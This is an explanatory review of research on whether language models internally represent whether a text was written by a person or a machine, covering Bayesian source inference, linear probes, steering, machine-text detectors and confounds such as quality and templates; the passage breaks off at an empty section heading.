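# How language models represent the origin of text, and how that affects training on synthetic data

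## What is text provenance, and why would a language model represent it?

The provenance of a text is where it came from: the person or program that wrote it, the collection it belongs to, and the process that made it. Provenance matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers now train them on both human-written text and text generated by earlier models. Machine-generated text used for training is usually called synthetic data. Developers generate some of it on purpose and collect some unknowingly from the web. Repeated training on synthetic data can reduce the quality and diversity of a model's output, an effect known as model collapse. A model that represents a document's origin could in principle learn something different from the document than a model that does not.

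A text's provenance includes whether a person or a machine wrote it and, if a machine did, which one. Self-recognition is a narrower matter, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. Texts of either origin also vary in quality and in whether they follow a template. An estate agent's listing is usually human and templated, a chatbot's short story may follow no template, and a badly scanned Victorian novel is human text of poor quality. If the human half of an experiment's dataset consists of careful essays and the machine half of formulaic answers, whatever separates the two halves could be responding to quality or format rather than origin.

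### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

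The model uses its last activation to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces next-token prediction to Markov and to Shannon, who predicted English one character at a time from tables of counts. The procedure does not require documents to be labelled with their authors.

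### Why prediction rewards inferring the source

Suppose that each training document comes from one of several sources, and that each source has its own habits of word choice. The best possible prediction of the next token is then a weighted sum:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(source | text so far) × P(next token | source, text so far)

The sum runs over the sources. The first factor is the posterior probability of a source, meaning its probability given the text so far, and the second is that source's prediction of what comes next. For example, one coin lands heads 80% of the time and another 20%, and someone picks one at random and keeps flipping it. Before the first flip, the probability of heads is one half. After two heads, the odds are 16 to 1 that it is the first coin, and the probability of a third head is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or about 0.76. A predictor that ignored which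 coin was in play would keep predicting one half and be less accurate on average.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show that this follows from the training objective, whatever the model's architecture. Loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data. If the data are a mixture, the model has to adjust its predictions as it gets evidence about the source. Text from the web is such a mixture, since no single document has the statistics of the whole. In one experiment, they trained small networks on two kinds of sequence, one where "Mr." was always followed by Dursley and another where it was always followed by Wonka. The trained network was uncertain at the first "Mr." and confident once a name had appeared. They suggest that real text is ambiguous at several levels, including "language, genre, author,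 and attitude", which a model resolves in turn. A model would also have to resolve whether the author is a machine.

Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, come close to the ideal weighted sum in cases where researchers can compute it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of any bias. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first model's advantage over the second was 2.293 bits across 256 flips, and the exact Bayesian calculation gives 2.290. The researchers also trained models on an equal mixture of three families of source without labeling which family produced each sequence. After four tokens, four-layer models were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal prediction.

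With only two sources, human and machine, the posterior is easiest to follow as log odds:

log [P(machine | text) / P(human | text)] = log [P(machine) / P(human)] + Σ log [P(token | machine, earlier tokens) / P(token | human, earlier tokens)]

The last sum runs over the tokens of the text, so each token adds one term to the total. Suppose each token of machine-generated text adds 0.1 nats of evidence for "machine" on average, a likelihood ratio of only 1.105 to 1. After 50 tokens the total is 5 nats, which turns even odds into e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. If only one document in ten is machine-generated, the odds after 50 tokens are still about 16 to 1.

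The same figures give a rough idea of how strong the incentive is. Compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start, one that weighted the two sources equally throughout would lose about 0.025 nats per token if the sources differ only slightly at each step, or about 25 nats over a thousand tokens. A predictor that started with equal weights and updated them would lose at most 0.69 nats (log 2) in total, however long the document, because it always gives the text at least half the probability that the true source does. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the inference at all, and the gain grows with the length of the document.

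The example's odds of 148 to 1 after 50 tokens look optimistic for ordinary prose. The sum is exact even though neighbouring tokens depend on one another, because each term takes the earlier tokens into account, but later tokens often repeat evidence that earlier ones supplied. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also model a language model's behaviour as prior log odds plus evidence, and they find that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples in the prompt. The true probabilities of "human" and "machine" text are also unknown. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, scored passages of 200 tokens by their average log probability under GPT-2, an early language model. Human passages averaged −3.46 and machine passages −3.00, but the standard deviation within each group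 was more than 0.4, nearly as large as the gap. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human passages, this detector caught 36% of the machine passages, and the best of the three they tried caught 59%. At ten tokens, the best caught about 11%. These detectors use cruder statistics than the ideal ratio, so a large model might infer more than they do.

The derivation also specifies only the output of an ideal predictor, not the internal computation that produces it. Nothing in it requires a model to divide sources into human and machine. A model might instead distinguish thousands of narrower sources, such as individual websites, without separately representing whether text is machine-written.

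### Probes, directions and steering

Researchers usually find out what an activation contains by fitting a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the text. The researchers choose the weights using texts whose origin they know, then test the probe on texts they held back. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of activations, and activations further along that direction get higher scores.

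A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation over human texts from the average over machine-generated ones. This difference in means works best on pairs, such as a person and a model answering the same question, because the subtraction cancels whatever the pair has in common, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It often gives a direction similar to a probe's. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two methods for compassion and honesty in two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity, averaged across layers, ranged from 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model to 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. The directions can differ because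 a probe's weights also depend on how activations vary within each class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows how, for this reason, the direction that best predicts a property can differ from the one that best changes behaviour.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine-generated text above a random human one. If two human texts score 1 and 4 and two machine texts score 3 and 9, the machine text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Steering instead changes the activations while the model is running. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or removes the part that lies along it, and observes whether the output changes.

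A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, could plausibly recover the model's estimate of a text's source. The most common probe, logistic regression, produces a score that is a log odds, and the log odds of the source build up by addition. If a model kept the running total along some direction in its activations, a linear probe could read it off. This doesn't prove that a linear readout exists, since a network could just as well store the same quantity in a curved or scattered form.

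*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proof. It shows that, under its assumptions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has final-layer activations that approximate a linear transformation of the log posterior probabilities of the hidden concepts behind the text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar result. Both results require the text to determine the concepts almost completely. That is a strong assumption for origin, because a reader thirty tokens into a document is usually still unsure who wrote it, and a running estimate would be most interesting at that point.

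The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode properties of their input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because language models represent some features in other ways, such as arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version only claims that some features are directions, so it is hard to refute and gives little reason to expect that any new feature is one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of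 the time, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, a probe for "human or machine" could perform poorly because the network divides up sources in some other way.

### Do models keep running beliefs?

The most direct evidence comes from artificial sequences for which the correct posterior is known. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a probability distribution over the states, called the belief state, and update it as tokens arrive.

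Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. They fitted probes to predict the exact belief state from the activations, using 1,000 positions late in each sequence, and tested them on another 4,000. At the best layer, R², the share of the variation in the belief state that the probe accounts for, ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

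A probe with thousands of weights can find structure in almost anything, so the controls matter more than the headline figure. When Balcells and colleagues shuffled the belief states among positions or replaced them with random ones, R² was extremely low. They also tested whether the activations held only a summary of the last token or two, by feeding the models sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before. Probes did better on the real process in most cases, although R² on the simplified sequences was often surprisingly high too. The models might also have represented only the next-token probabilities, from which a probe could reconstruct the belief state. In two of the four families of processes, the activations held more information than those probabilities could explain. Results for a third family were mixed. In the fourth, the belief state and the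 next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can separate them.

Balcells and colleagues then altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief state. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief state did not move predictions towards the same target. The researchers did not determine whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions.

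Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, are more sceptical. They too could decode belief states from a pretrained model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and change its predictions by intervening on them. But the candidate algorithm that most strongly influenced the output, among those they compared, used only a window of recent tokens. They conclude that language models approximate the ideal inference without carrying it out. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe did well but the intervention failed entirely, even when they replaced the whole activation at that layer and position.

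Both studies support the view that activations contain something like a running posterior, but this is far from showing that models track provenance in the same way. The studies use strings of two to eight symbols, where the correct posterior is known at each position. Nobody can compute the correct posterior for whether a human or a machine wrote a text, so a probe for origin has to learn from labels. Such a probe can show that activations separate the two classes, but not that the model is tracking the odds.

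### Readable, used, effective in training

Work on provenance in language models makes three different claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest claim is that provenance is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations. Testing this requires controls and scoring the probe on held-out texts, ideally from sources and topics absent from its training set. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one standard control, which assigns random labels to words to measure how well a probe can score by memorising vocabulary.

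A stronger claim is that the model uses provenance when it produces output. To test this, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two claims. In a small transformer trained on strings of brackets, probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the bracket waiting to be closed. Erasing depth and distance from the activations barely affected performance, but blocking the route by which the model looked up the open bracket destroyed it.

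An intervention can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction, even when the model uses the property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, a property that the model is known to use. Along each direction, they replaced one person's value with a second person's and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted less well but cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by searching directly for an effective direction. The unpenalised probe had put its weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. A researcher who tested for provenance with only an unpenalised probe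 might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

The strongest claim is that provenance changes how training on a document updates the model's weights. Showing that a model uses provenance when it produces output does not establish this. The mixture formula allows for it, because a model could lower its loss on a machine-generated document by adjusting only its predictions for machine sources. But the same weights serve every source, so the model could just as well adjust its predictions for human text too. Neither the formula nor probing or steering a finished model can settle which happens. A proper test would train two models on the same documents, varying only the signal of where those documents came from, then compare them on text without that signal.

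## Can human and machine-generated text be told apart in a model's activations?

A linear probe can usually separate human from machine-generated text using the activations of a language model not trained for the task. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, compared such probes with 16 other detectors on 16 datasets. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, the probes were best or tied for best on all 16 datasets. A classifier that reads the text directly can also do well, but the probes leave the language model's weights fixed, so whatever they find was already in its activations.

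### How the probes work

The researchers ran each text through Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and kept each layer's activation at the last token, which can draw on the whole text. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 100. They then fitted a logistic regression for each layer, scaled its weight vector to length one, and averaged the 32 layers' scores. Skipping the reduction made almost no difference, so the reduction did not create the separation. A single regression on all the layers at once did about as well on familiar data but slightly worse on new data.

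The 16 datasets come from four public benchmarks. They differ by domain in DetectRL, by the language of social media posts in MultiSocial, by the model that generated the text in RAID, and by the Wikipedia writing task in TSM-Bench. Each dataset supplied 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them written by humans. Eight of the rival detectors need no training examples and mostly rely on token probabilities or on how a model rewrites the text. The other eight learn from labelled texts. The strongest of these was often RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers retrained in full for each dataset.

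The table gives AUROC averaged over each benchmark's four datasets. For the "new dataset" columns, the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | What varies | Probe, same dataset | Probe, new dataset | Probe's weakest new dataset | RoBERTa, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.944 (news) | 0.853 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 0.939 | 0.895 | 0.870 (Chinese) | 0.764 |
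| RAID | Generating model | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.927 (Cohere) | 0.947 |
| TSM-Bench | Writing task | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.809 (extending a paragraph) | 0.788 |

Wikipedia tasks were the hardest. Even on familiar data, the probe scored only 0.896 when a model had rewritten human text in a different style. Its largest lead was on paragraph extension, where it scored 0.942 and the best competing method scored 0.754. Averaging the activations over all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, lowered the probe's score by 0.155 on this task and by at most 0.085 on the others. The larger drop may be because paragraph-extension texts mix human and machine writing.

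The gain on new datasets is smaller than Quaremba and colleagues suggest in their summary. They give it as 11 points (0.11 of AUROC), which is close to the largest gain on any dataset. Averaged over all 16, the probe leads the best of the four rivals in that comparison by just under 6 points. They also left out the detectors that need no training, which lose nothing when the data change. One of these, Binoculars, scored 0.931 on text from Cohere's model, slightly above the transferred probe's 0.927. Because each transfer stays within one benchmark, the training and test texts can share prompts, generators and cleaning steps.

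The separation appears early in the network. Using only the first layer, the probe scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on the Wikipedia tasks, not far above guessing, but performance levelled off at about layer 5 on familiar data and about layer 10 on new data. Larger models helped a little. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score by up to 0.048, while a one-billion-parameter Llama model lowered it by at most 0.034.

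Longer texts were easier to classify, as one would expect if evidence builds up token by token. On arXiv abstracts, the probe scored 0.850 with 25 characters, 0.966 with 125 and 0.997 with 400. The score at 25 characters looks too high, because that is only about five tokens, which in ordinary prose carry little evidence of who wrote them. Chatbots probably open abstracts in stock ways, in which case the probe is detecting a habit of one genre.

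### Is the boundary a straight one?

Quaremba and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the middle-layer activations. Unlike a linear probe, these can learn a curved boundary between the two classes. Performance fell as the classifiers became more complex, on both familiar and new data. If the boundary were curved, the more flexible classifiers should have performed better.

This result supports using a linear probe, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary. A flexible network can also represent a straight boundary, so with enough data and careful training it should do at least as well as the linear probe. The network did worse even on texts similar to its training data, which suggests that it overfit.

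The probes also needed few labelled examples. On one dataset from each benchmark, they did well with 10 to 100 texts and improved little after that, while RoBERTa needed far more. A probe with 4,096 adjustable weights could not find a faint or complicated signal from so few examples, so human and machine texts must differ strongly along directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway.

The score also tracks how much a machine has changed a text. The researchers took 800 human texts that a language model had polished, from barely to heavily, and measured how much each differed from the original in wording and meaning. The layer-averaged probe's scores correlated strongly with all three measures of change, although it was trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". In a small follow-up, the probe correctly classified 85% of 200 texts as human, edited or generated, compared with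 65% for RoBERTa. Quaremba and colleagues describe this as a continuous spectrum of "machineness". A more modest interpretation is that a heavily edited text contains more machine-chosen words, so any score that adds up evidence from words will rise with the amount of editing.

### Is machine text more compressed?

To explain why a straight boundary works, Quaremba and colleagues compared the shapes of the two sets of activations using four measures:

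- **Entropy** is high when the variation is spread over many directions and low when a few directions account for most of it.
- **Effective rank** turns a similar quantity into a count of the directions in use.
- **Anisotropy** is the share of the total variance that lies along the single most important direction.
- **Intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally. A crumpled sheet of paper fills three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. The estimate comes from comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

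The formula for effective rank shows how such measures work:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total spread along direction i (formally, the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values). If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the effective rank is about 1.8.

Machine-generated text occupied a narrower and simpler region of activation space than human text. Its activations had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension, and in most middle and later layers they had higher anisotropy. This pattern held for Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews, and in selected datasets from the other benchmarks. It was sometimes weaker where a dataset mixed several generators or included texts altered to fool detectors.

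The researchers call this a "plausible explanation" for the linear separation, but a difference in how spread out two groups are doesn't establish that a flat boundary can divide them. If a small ball of points sits at the centre of a large one, the small ball is far more compressed, yet no flat boundary separates the two. Two balls of equal size placed side by side can be separated perfectly, even though they are equally compressed. The linear probe depends on the two groups having different centres, which none of the four measures captures.

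Each measure also describes a whole collection of texts, so it may partly reflect how many writers produced them and how similar the prompts were. Human texts on Wikipedia come from thousands of editors, while a handful of models wrote the machine texts, often from similar prompts. A collection by one human author might look compressed too. Quaremba and colleagues did not change the spread of the activations to see whether the separation changed, and they acknowledge that other properties may contribute.

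### Other ways to find the direction

How researchers look for a direction can matter more than which model they use. *RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of human and machine texts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and uses the first principal component of the differences at each layer as the direction. A text's score is its average position along these directions, over all tokens and layers. The method classifies the text as human or machine by comparing this score with a threshold chosen on the training texts. With 512 training pairs and Llama-3.1-8B as the observing model, it averaged 0.963 on texts from the generator used in training and 0.935 on texts from another generator. The result was 0.916 when the researchers trained on three domains and tested on a fourth.

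In their 2026 comparison, Quaremba and colleagues ran *RepreGuard* on Llama-3-8B, where it had scored 0.932 in the original tests. It still averaged 0.951 on familiar data from DetectRL, the benchmark its inventors had used, but it did much worse on the others. It averaged 0.773 on RAID, 0.706 on MultiSocial and 0.534 on the Wikipedia tasks, where it was barely better than guessing. When trained on one DetectRL domain and tested on another, it averaged 0.604.

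Part of the drop between domains may come from the threshold. All 16 of the detector's same-dataset scores in that comparison are multiples of 0.002, which is what yes-or-no verdicts on 500 texts would produce. Continuous scores would allow much finer steps in AUROC. If the scores do come from verdicts, a threshold that suits Reddit but not arXiv would lower the reported AUROC even if the direction ranked the arXiv texts perfectly. The original figures seem to have the same flaw. In one test, *RepreGuard* reports an AUROC of 0.980 for a detector that caught 99% of machine texts with almost no false alarms, but such a detector must have an AUROC of about 0.99 or more.

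The way a direction is built also affects how well it separates human from machine-generated text. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) compared three ways of building a direction from the same DetectRL texts, training on news articles and testing on reviews. The first principal component of the differences scored 0.508, the difference in means 0.883 and logistic regression 0.952. The first principal component captures whatever varies most among the differences, which could be topic or length, while logistic regression is fitted to separate the classes.

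Their own detector, *SV-Detect*, uses the logistic-regression directions. It averages a text's activations over all tokens, measures the cosine similarity between that average and the direction at each layer, and feeds the layer scores to a second logistic regression. The observing model is usually GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small model from 2021. GPT-Neo was the worst of the 18 observing models that Chen and colleagues tried with *RepreGuard*, with an AUROC of 0.497. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained both methods on RAID, *RepreGuard* scored 0.550 with GPT-Neo and 0.963 with Llama-3.1-8B, while *SV-Detect* scored 0.999 with either. GPT-Neo's activations therefore contain information about a text's origin that *RepreGuard* failed to extract.

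*SV-Detect* performs less well on some kinds of unfamiliar text. With GPT-Neo, its scores on unfamiliar DetectRL domains ranged from 0.818 to 0.994, and the lowest came from training on creative writing and testing on news. Replacing GPT-Neo with a small Qwen model raised the lowest score to 0.940. In a harder test, which used different benchmarks for training and testing, the detector averaged 0.943 on DetectRL after training on 500 pairs from MIRAGE, in which GPT-3.5 had polished the human texts. When it was trained on DetectRL and tested on MIRAGE, it averaged 0.894, while an ordinary text classifier, a large RoBERTa trained on the same texts, scored 0.918.

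### What the directions respond to

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva examined their directions by applying the final step that a model uses to turn activations into scores for the next token. In four models from three families, the machine end of the direction favoured "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors". The human end was less consistent and tended towards casual words such as "anyway", "basically" and "really". They also trained a classifier on counts of dashes, formal connectives, formatting marks and similar cues. It scored 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, where the full method was nearly perfect, and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, where a version of the full method with extra training data scored 0.94 to 0.99. The activations therefore contain information that these counts miss, but that information could still be about style.

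Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and the hope is that each stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers added up each feature's activity over a whole text and trained an ensemble of decision trees on the totals to separate human from machine text. Layer 16 worked best, and the features beat the raw activations. That comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers summed the features but averaged the activations. A sum grows with the length of the text, and text length varies a lot between the generators in their dataset.

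Two layer-16 features, 3608 and 4645, could each detect machine text across many domains and generators with only a threshold. To interpret them, the researchers strengthened or weakened each feature while Gemma generated text and asked GPT-4o to describe the change. Strengthening 3608 produced long sentences with many clauses, and strengthening 4645 made claims more assertive. Among other features that detected machine text well, 6587 produced long-winded introductions and 8264 produced repetition.

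These labels are approximate. The researchers read the texts that activated feature 3608 most and found misplaced numbers and symbols, including a list numbered up to 90 with most entries blank. A public catalogue of features links feature 4645 to keywords about diabetes. Still, the labels mostly describe how a text is written, and none of the features that worked best simply marks text as machine-written.

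The failures are consistent with this. On text from the older FLAN and T0 models, the two general features did worse than guessing. Student essays and restaurant reviews were the hardest domains, apparently because models imitate their informal style well. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that machine text is easy to detect with a default prompt but hard to detect when the prompt asks for a different style. Separate tests are needed to show whether activations still differ by origin when style, quality and templates are held constant.

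### One direction or several?

If "machine-written" were a single direction, probes trained on different datasets should find nearly the same one. Quaremba and colleagues compared the directions from all 16 datasets at layer 16 using cosine similarity. Directions from the same benchmark were highly similar, and those from different benchmarks were moderately similar. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even moderate similarity is far from chance. But activations vary mainly along a few directions, which makes probes more likely to agree than random directions. Probes that measured formality would also produce similar directions across datasets in which machine text is more formal than human text.

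The RAID results are a reason to doubt that one direction separates all machine text from human text. Some RAID texts come from chat models, which developers have trained further to answer as assistants, and others come from models without that training. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested two detectors on RAID, one trained on DetectRL and one on MIRAGE, whose machine texts all come from chat models. They allowed each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The DetectRL detector caught 65% of the chat models' texts but only 27% of the others, and the MIRAGE detector caught 71% and 10%. Both had evidently learned, in large part, to recognize the style of an assistant. A detector trained on RAID caught nearly all texts of both kinds, so the activations do separate the other models' texts from human ones, but not along the direction learned from chat models' texts.

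Quaremba and colleagues say that they have not established a universal direction, and that many other properties of a text could be mixed in with its origin. They also leave causality open, because their experiments read the activations without changing them. *SV-Detect* does no steering either, although "SV" stands for "steering vectors". Kuznetsov and colleagues did steer, and strengthening features changed how Gemma wrote. They did not test whether Gemma responds differently to a text because a machine appears to have written it.

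## Do these signals track origin, or quality, templates and style?

A probe that separates human from machine-generated text may be responding to something other than origin. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic regression had the same fault, with its highest scores on punctuation across 2.8 million tokens of other text.

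Probes that read only the last token are especially prone to this error. It probably doesn't explain the machine-text direction that Quaremba and colleagues found, because their probes still worked when they averaged the activations over every token. But averaging would not remove differences in quality, format or phrasing, because these occur throughout a text.

A little algebra shows how such differences get into a direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that machine origin, higher quality and the use of a template each shift a text's average activation by a fixed vector: **o**, **q** and **t**. For a dataset's machine and human texts, this gives

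difference in means = **o** + Δq × **q** + Δt × **t**

Here Δq is the gap in average quality between the two groups, and Δt is the gap in the share of texts that follow a template. If 80% of the machine texts and 20% of the human texts are templated, Δt is 0.6. The direction then contains 0.6**t** even if **o** is zero, and a classifier that used only templates would be right 80% of the time. How much this matters depends on whether models represent quality and templates.

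### Quality

Activations carry information about quality. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human-graded essays that answered eight different questions. They gave a model each essay with its question and an instruction to evaluate it, then recorded the last-token output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. For each head, they fitted a linear probe to the essays on seven of the questions and tested it on the eighth. They measured agreement between the probe's scores and the graders' scores with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

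The best heads averaged 0.654 in Qwen3-8B and 0.652 in Llama-2-7B, while the best of six purpose-built scoring systems averaged 0.597. This comparison is biased in the probes' favor, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the test essays to choose the best head, from among 1,024 in Llama-2-7B.

The instruction to evaluate the essay also matters. When Chi and colleagues gave Llama-2 only the essay, the average fell from 0.652 to 0.527, below all six older systems. Studies of machine-generated text usually do the same, running the text through a model without asking for a judgement. An average of 0.527 is still far above chance, but some of it may come from essay length, which graders of school essays tend to reward and which Chi and colleagues do not report controlling for. A probe for machine text could therefore pick up quality, but probably less of it than the figures obtained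 with the instruction suggest.

"Quality" is also hard to isolate as a single property. Chi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each trait that the graders marked, such as content or organisation. For five of the eight questions, the average cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all three models they compared, so a probe for one trait would also respond to the others.

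### Steering away from back-translation

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) defined quality by origin. They took human-written sentences in 11 languages, used a small translation model to translate them into another language and back, and treated the results as poorer versions of the originals. For each language and layer, they subtracted the mean activation of the back-translations from that of the originals and called the difference the quality direction. The pairs share nearly the same content, so topic can't explain the difference. Linear probes distinguished originals from back-translations with peak accuracy of about 0.75 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.77 in Llama-3.1-70B.

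The researchers then added the quality direction to the activations of four models while the models wrote labelled examples for two tasks, judging sentiment and identifying topics. They trained a small classifier on the examples and tested it on human text. When the prompt contained no sample texts, steering at an early layer improved the classifier's score in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language. The average gain ranged from 2.3 to 4.6 points of F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Steering also tended to make the generated examples more varied.

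These gains are weaker evidence for a quality direction than they look. For each combination, Cegin and colleagues tried four steering strengths and kept the one that did best on validation data, but they tried the unsteered model only once. When they used a single strength for each model and layer, the number of improved combinations fell from 43 to 35.

For comparison, the researchers also built a direction for each language, pointing towards it from the other languages. Adding a language direction at an early layer helped in 38 of the 44 combinations. Yet in both Llama models, the language direction was almost exactly opposite to the quality direction for eight of the 11 languages. For Slovenian, one of the eight, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the language improved the score by 4.0 points, and steering it towards quality improved the score by 4.5. If opposite pushes both help, the benefit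 may come from disturbing the model enough to vary its output. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so they can't rule out that a random push of the same size would also have helped. Fluency, as rated by another language model, did not improve significantly.

Even if steering worked as intended, this experiment couldn't separate quality from origin, because every back-translated sentence is both machine-made and, by assumption, worse. Many of the human sentences were professional translations, so the direction partly contrasts human translation with machine translation. A chatbot's fluent essay might fall on either side of that contrast.

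### Text types and templates

Activations also contain information about what kind of text a passage is. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over each passage and trained simple classifiers on the averages. One dataset was text generated by a chat version of Mistral, which GPT-4 had sorted into instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model wrote all of these passages, so differences in origin can't explain the score. On web pages sorted into eight overlapping categories, such as news reports and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71.

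As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of Mistral with random weights, and the probes did worse. The trained model must therefore contribute something beyond the words it receives. They conclude that their probes do not rely on spurious cues, but the control can't establish that, because training improves a network's representation of many properties, including ones that match the labels by accident.

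In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences, called templates, that recur across a collection of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template but almost no words. In summaries of film reviews, 95% of the models' texts contained at least one of the most common six-word templates, compared with 38% of human texts. In news summaries, about 90% of the models' texts did, compared with about 36% of human texts.

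The gap nearly disappears for summaries of medical evidence, where 88% of the models' texts and 83% of the human ones contained a template. Longer texts are more likely to contain one, so Shaib and colleagues also counted templates per word. By that measure, all nine models used templates more often than humans did in film and news summaries, but only two did in medical summaries. Medical reviews follow a formula whoever writes them, so a detector that relied on templates would do well on film summaries and badly on medical ones.

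Models also seem to get most of their templates from human-written text. Shaib and colleagues searched a sample of the data used to train OLMo-7B, an open model, and found 75% of the model's templates there, compared with 34% of other sequences from its output. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) applies the same method to literary and other prose. Of the 50 most common templates in the models' passages, only 15 were less frequent in the human paragraphs. Machine text may therefore differ from human text more in how often it uses familiar patterns than in which patterns it uses.

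Both studies analyse text, not activations, and none of the probing studies described here tests for templated text. The closest result is from Kuznetsov and colleagues, who made Gemma repeat itself by strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature. There is fairly good evidence that **q** in the equation above is not zero, but only indirect evidence that **t** is not zero.

### Which corpus, and which model?

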